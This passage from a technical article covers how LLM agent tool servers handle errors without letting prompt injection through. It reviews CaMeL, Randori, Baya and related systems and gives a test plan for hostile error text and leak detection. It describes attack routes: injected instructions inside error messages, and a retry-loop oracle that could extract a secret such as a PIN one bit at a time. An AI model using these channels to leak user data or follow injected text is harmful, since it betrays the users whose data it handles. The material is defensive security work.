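The program above can fail, for instance if Ana's email contains no date. CaMeL then lets the planning model correct the program, but the model needs information about the error to do so. An ordinary error message might quote the text found in place of a date. If that text were an attacker's instruction, it would reach the one model that CaMeL is supposed to protect. CaMeL therefore censors errors that depend on untrusted data before passing them to the planning model.

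Censoring the text of an error message doesn't hide the fact that the program failed. If a program fails only when an account balance is above €10,000, the failure reveals one bit about the balance.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain why the loop that retries failed programs makes this leak worse. The loop runs outside the interpreter, so CaMeL does not track what flows through it. Each new attempt starts without labels, although it depends on the previous failure. Software that controls the retries could test a different bit of the secret each time and recover all of it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 attempts would be enough (2¹⁴ = 16,384).

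This is a weakness in the design, but an email alone would not be enough to exploit it. The planning model writes its programs from the user's request, so an attacker would need some way to get useful queries into those programs. A limit of four attempts also caps this leak at four bits per request, though an attacker may be able to collect more from later requests.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest replacing exceptions with results that state whether an operation succeeded, so that the program can process both outcomes the same way. They also recommend that both outcomes take the same time. These changes help only if the result keeps its label. If the program books a flight after a success and stops after a failure, an observer still learns which happened.

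### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its rules on data. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Each figure comes from 16 tasks, attempted three times each.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
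| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are 19 to 27 percentage points. The policies clearly lowered performance, because many banking tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill that it finds in a file. Censored errors do not explain the drop, since the only intended difference between the two versions of CaMeL was whether they checked policies. The effect of censoring errors alone on performance remains unknown.

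Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. This figure is uncertain because their reference for it leads to an unrelated work, but it may cover a wider set of tasks and other models.

CaMeL's policies prevented few additional attacks in this test. Across both models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without the policies, and none succeeded in 588 with them. Most of the protection therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. The policies might have prevented more attacks if the injections had been designed specifically for CaMeL.

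Tallam and Miller suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by matching each check to the risk of the action. Reading public data would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer would need full approval. They expect that users who see fewer prompts will be less likely to approve everything without reading it, but they did not test the scheme on CaMeL.

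### Later systems that restrict errors

Randori avoids CaMeL's untracked retry loop by having the model write a program and test it against simulated tools before the agent runs it on the real account. The simulated responses contain nothing secret or untrusted, so the model can read every error in full. Testing first also keeps a program that fails after making a payment from repeating the payment when it restarts. But the simulated tools can't reproduce every fault, and Randori does not detect violations of its data rules until the real run. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file.

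*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Baya, a web agent that returns some errors from real runs. Its planning model writes a complete program before the agent opens the website. The program may use only operations from a prepared list, and each operation's description includes every error it may produce, such as "entity not found" or "authentication expired".

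If the program fails, the planning model gets a restricted error message and can revise the program up to three times. In one example, a shop's documentation lists a quantity as optional, but the live website rejects requests without one. The model is allowed to see that `quantity` is missing, but not to see product descriptions, reviews or usernames, because outsiders can write these. For a search, the model receives the number of results but not their contents, which is enough to distinguish an empty result from a failure.

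Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that had the same list of operations and a browser. In a separate security test on two websites, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the ordinary agent. Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds compared with 87 for the ordinary agent.

This protection assumes that the website's operations never quote untrusted text in their errors. Chow and colleagues treat an operation that quotes such text as breaching its contract and exclude it from their threat model. The airline service in the earlier example, which quotes free-text fields in its errors, would break this rule. A developer who copies Baya's design therefore needs to put templates between the website and the planning model, or at least test that each operation meets the assumption.

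Two other systems use a programming language's type checks, which examine code before it runs. In *LACUNA* (2026), a program can ask a model to write a missing piece of code. If the compiler rejects the code, the model receives the error messages and tries again. These messages mainly describe the model's own code, so an outsider has little opportunity to insert text into them. After a fixed number of attempts, the program gets an exception and can use a fallback. However, an exception handler around one request may also catch failures from requests nested inside it, and so respond to the wrong problem.

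*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that wraps secret values in a type called `Classified`. Converting one of these values to text produces only asterisks, so accidentally including it in an error message does not disclose the secret. The system also has two output channels, so when the agent prints a secret, the model sees the asterisks and the user sees the real value on their screen. The language therefore supports separate messages for the model and the user, but the system protects only values that somebody has marked as secret.

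### A test plan for a tool server

The plan below uses the booking server. Each test checks the response to the caller, the log, the text that reaches the model and the actual state of the booking.

| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Unknown tool | The server returns protocol error -32602. An invented name and the name of a hidden tool get the same response. |
| Missing field | The server returns a tool execution error that names the field. It makes no booking. |
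| Wrong type | The error gives the expected type. The server does not turn "yes" into false. |
| Oversized input | The server refuses the call before it parses the contents. Other users' calls still work. |
| Dependency timeout | After a payment request, the server reports the outcome as unknown. A retry with the same idempotency key charges the card only once. |
| Failed check | The server refuses a refund, and the log records that the check did not run. |
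| Hostile error text | The model does not call an unrelated tool or put private data in an argument. |
| Any of these faults on another route or transport | The code and wording follow the same template, and no internal detail appears. |

A transport is the means by which messages travel, such as an ordinary web request or a connection that stays open.

A tester can easily find leaks by putting a marker, a random string such as `canary-58213`, in an exception's text and then triggering the exception. The marker should appear in the log but not in the caller's response or the model's input. A test password should contain a different marker, which should not appear even in the log. This method works for secrets of any format.

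Oracles leak information without quoting it, so markers do not reveal them. To find them, the tester compares pairs of responses that should look the same, such as the responses to requests for a nonexistent tool and a hidden one. The tester should compare status codes, message lengths and response times. Response times vary by chance, so the tester needs to repeat each pair of requests many times.

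The number of tests grows quickly but remains manageable for a computer. For example, testing seven faults on five routes and two transports takes 70 cases. The test program should read the list of routes from the server so that it includes a new route even if its developer forgot about error handling.

Triggering real faults takes some preparation, and the fault injection methods described earlier can help. Baya uses a simpler approach, in which its planning model writes tests along with each program. The tests replace the website with mocks (simple imitations) that return failed requests, invalid JSON, empty lists and missing fields, and check that the program reports an error instead of inventing an answer. But a mock behaves only as its author expects. The missing quantity in the shop example was discovered only on the live website, so a test plan also needs runs against a copy of the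 real service.

Tests with hostile errors should use harmless goals, such as sending a marker to a test address, and should include both crude and well-disguised errors. Models do not always respond the same way, so one refusal is weak evidence of safety. Even if a model resists 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. Repeating one attack many times reveals little about how the model handles other attacks. In one set of tests, Randori resisted all 141 attacks, but these were 47 cases run three times each. Garby and colleagues therefore conclude only that the true resistance rate is probably above 92.4%.

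### Do short errors prevent debugging and recovery?

When an error contains only a code and a reference number, operators can find the rest in the log, but outside developers cannot read the log and have to ask for help. RFC 9457 allows the `instance` address to lead to more information, so a server could offer developers who sign in a report with sensitive details removed. The RFC advises against including stack traces there. On a developer's own computer, a debug mode can safely show everything, as long as it is off by default.

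Vague errors also appear to make it harder for models to recover. *ToolCritic* (2025) gave models feedback on their mistakes with tools. General descriptions of the error helped less than full feedback, especially when the mistake was in a tool argument. Without feedback, the best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, succeeded in only 14.15% of cases, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models.

This result is evidence against messages such as "request failed", but not against good templates, which can name the faulty argument, state the rule it broke and list the permitted values. Good templates omit file paths, memory addresses and other people's text, which would not help a model correct an error such as an invalid date.

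Detailed feedback does not ensure recovery either. *CCTU* (2026) gave models detailed reports whenever they broke one of a task's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, and every other model corrected less than 60%. OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%. Longer reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

Seeing a failed call can make a very small model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured the probabilities models assigned to a set of possible next actions in a code repair task. For SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, the probability of the call that had just failed rose from 8.9% to 85.6%. These probabilities compare only the listed actions, so they do not measure how often the model would repeat the call in normal use. In another set of tests, the effect appeared with several types of error, which suggests that rewording the error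 message would not remove it.

Where a model reads an error may also matter. Woo and colleagues compared errors left in the tool's result with the same guidance placed in a note from the software or in a new user message. Moving an error into a user message is a security risk because the model may treat it as the user's instruction. A host should put only text from its own templates there, never text from a tool server.

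Baya's results suggest that an agent can work well with restricted errors, since the agent that received them completed more tasks than the ordinary agent. But the two agents also planned differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the errors. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks, once with raw errors and once with templates, and measure how often it recovers and how often an attack succeeds. None of the experiments discussed here did this.

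The drawback of templates is clearest when an unanticipated error occurs, because the model gets a general message with a reference number and no advice, even if the raw exception contained a useful hint. In many such cases, the fault is in the server and the model could not have fixed it anyway. An operator can search the log for the exceptions that most often lead to the general message and write templates for those a model could correct.
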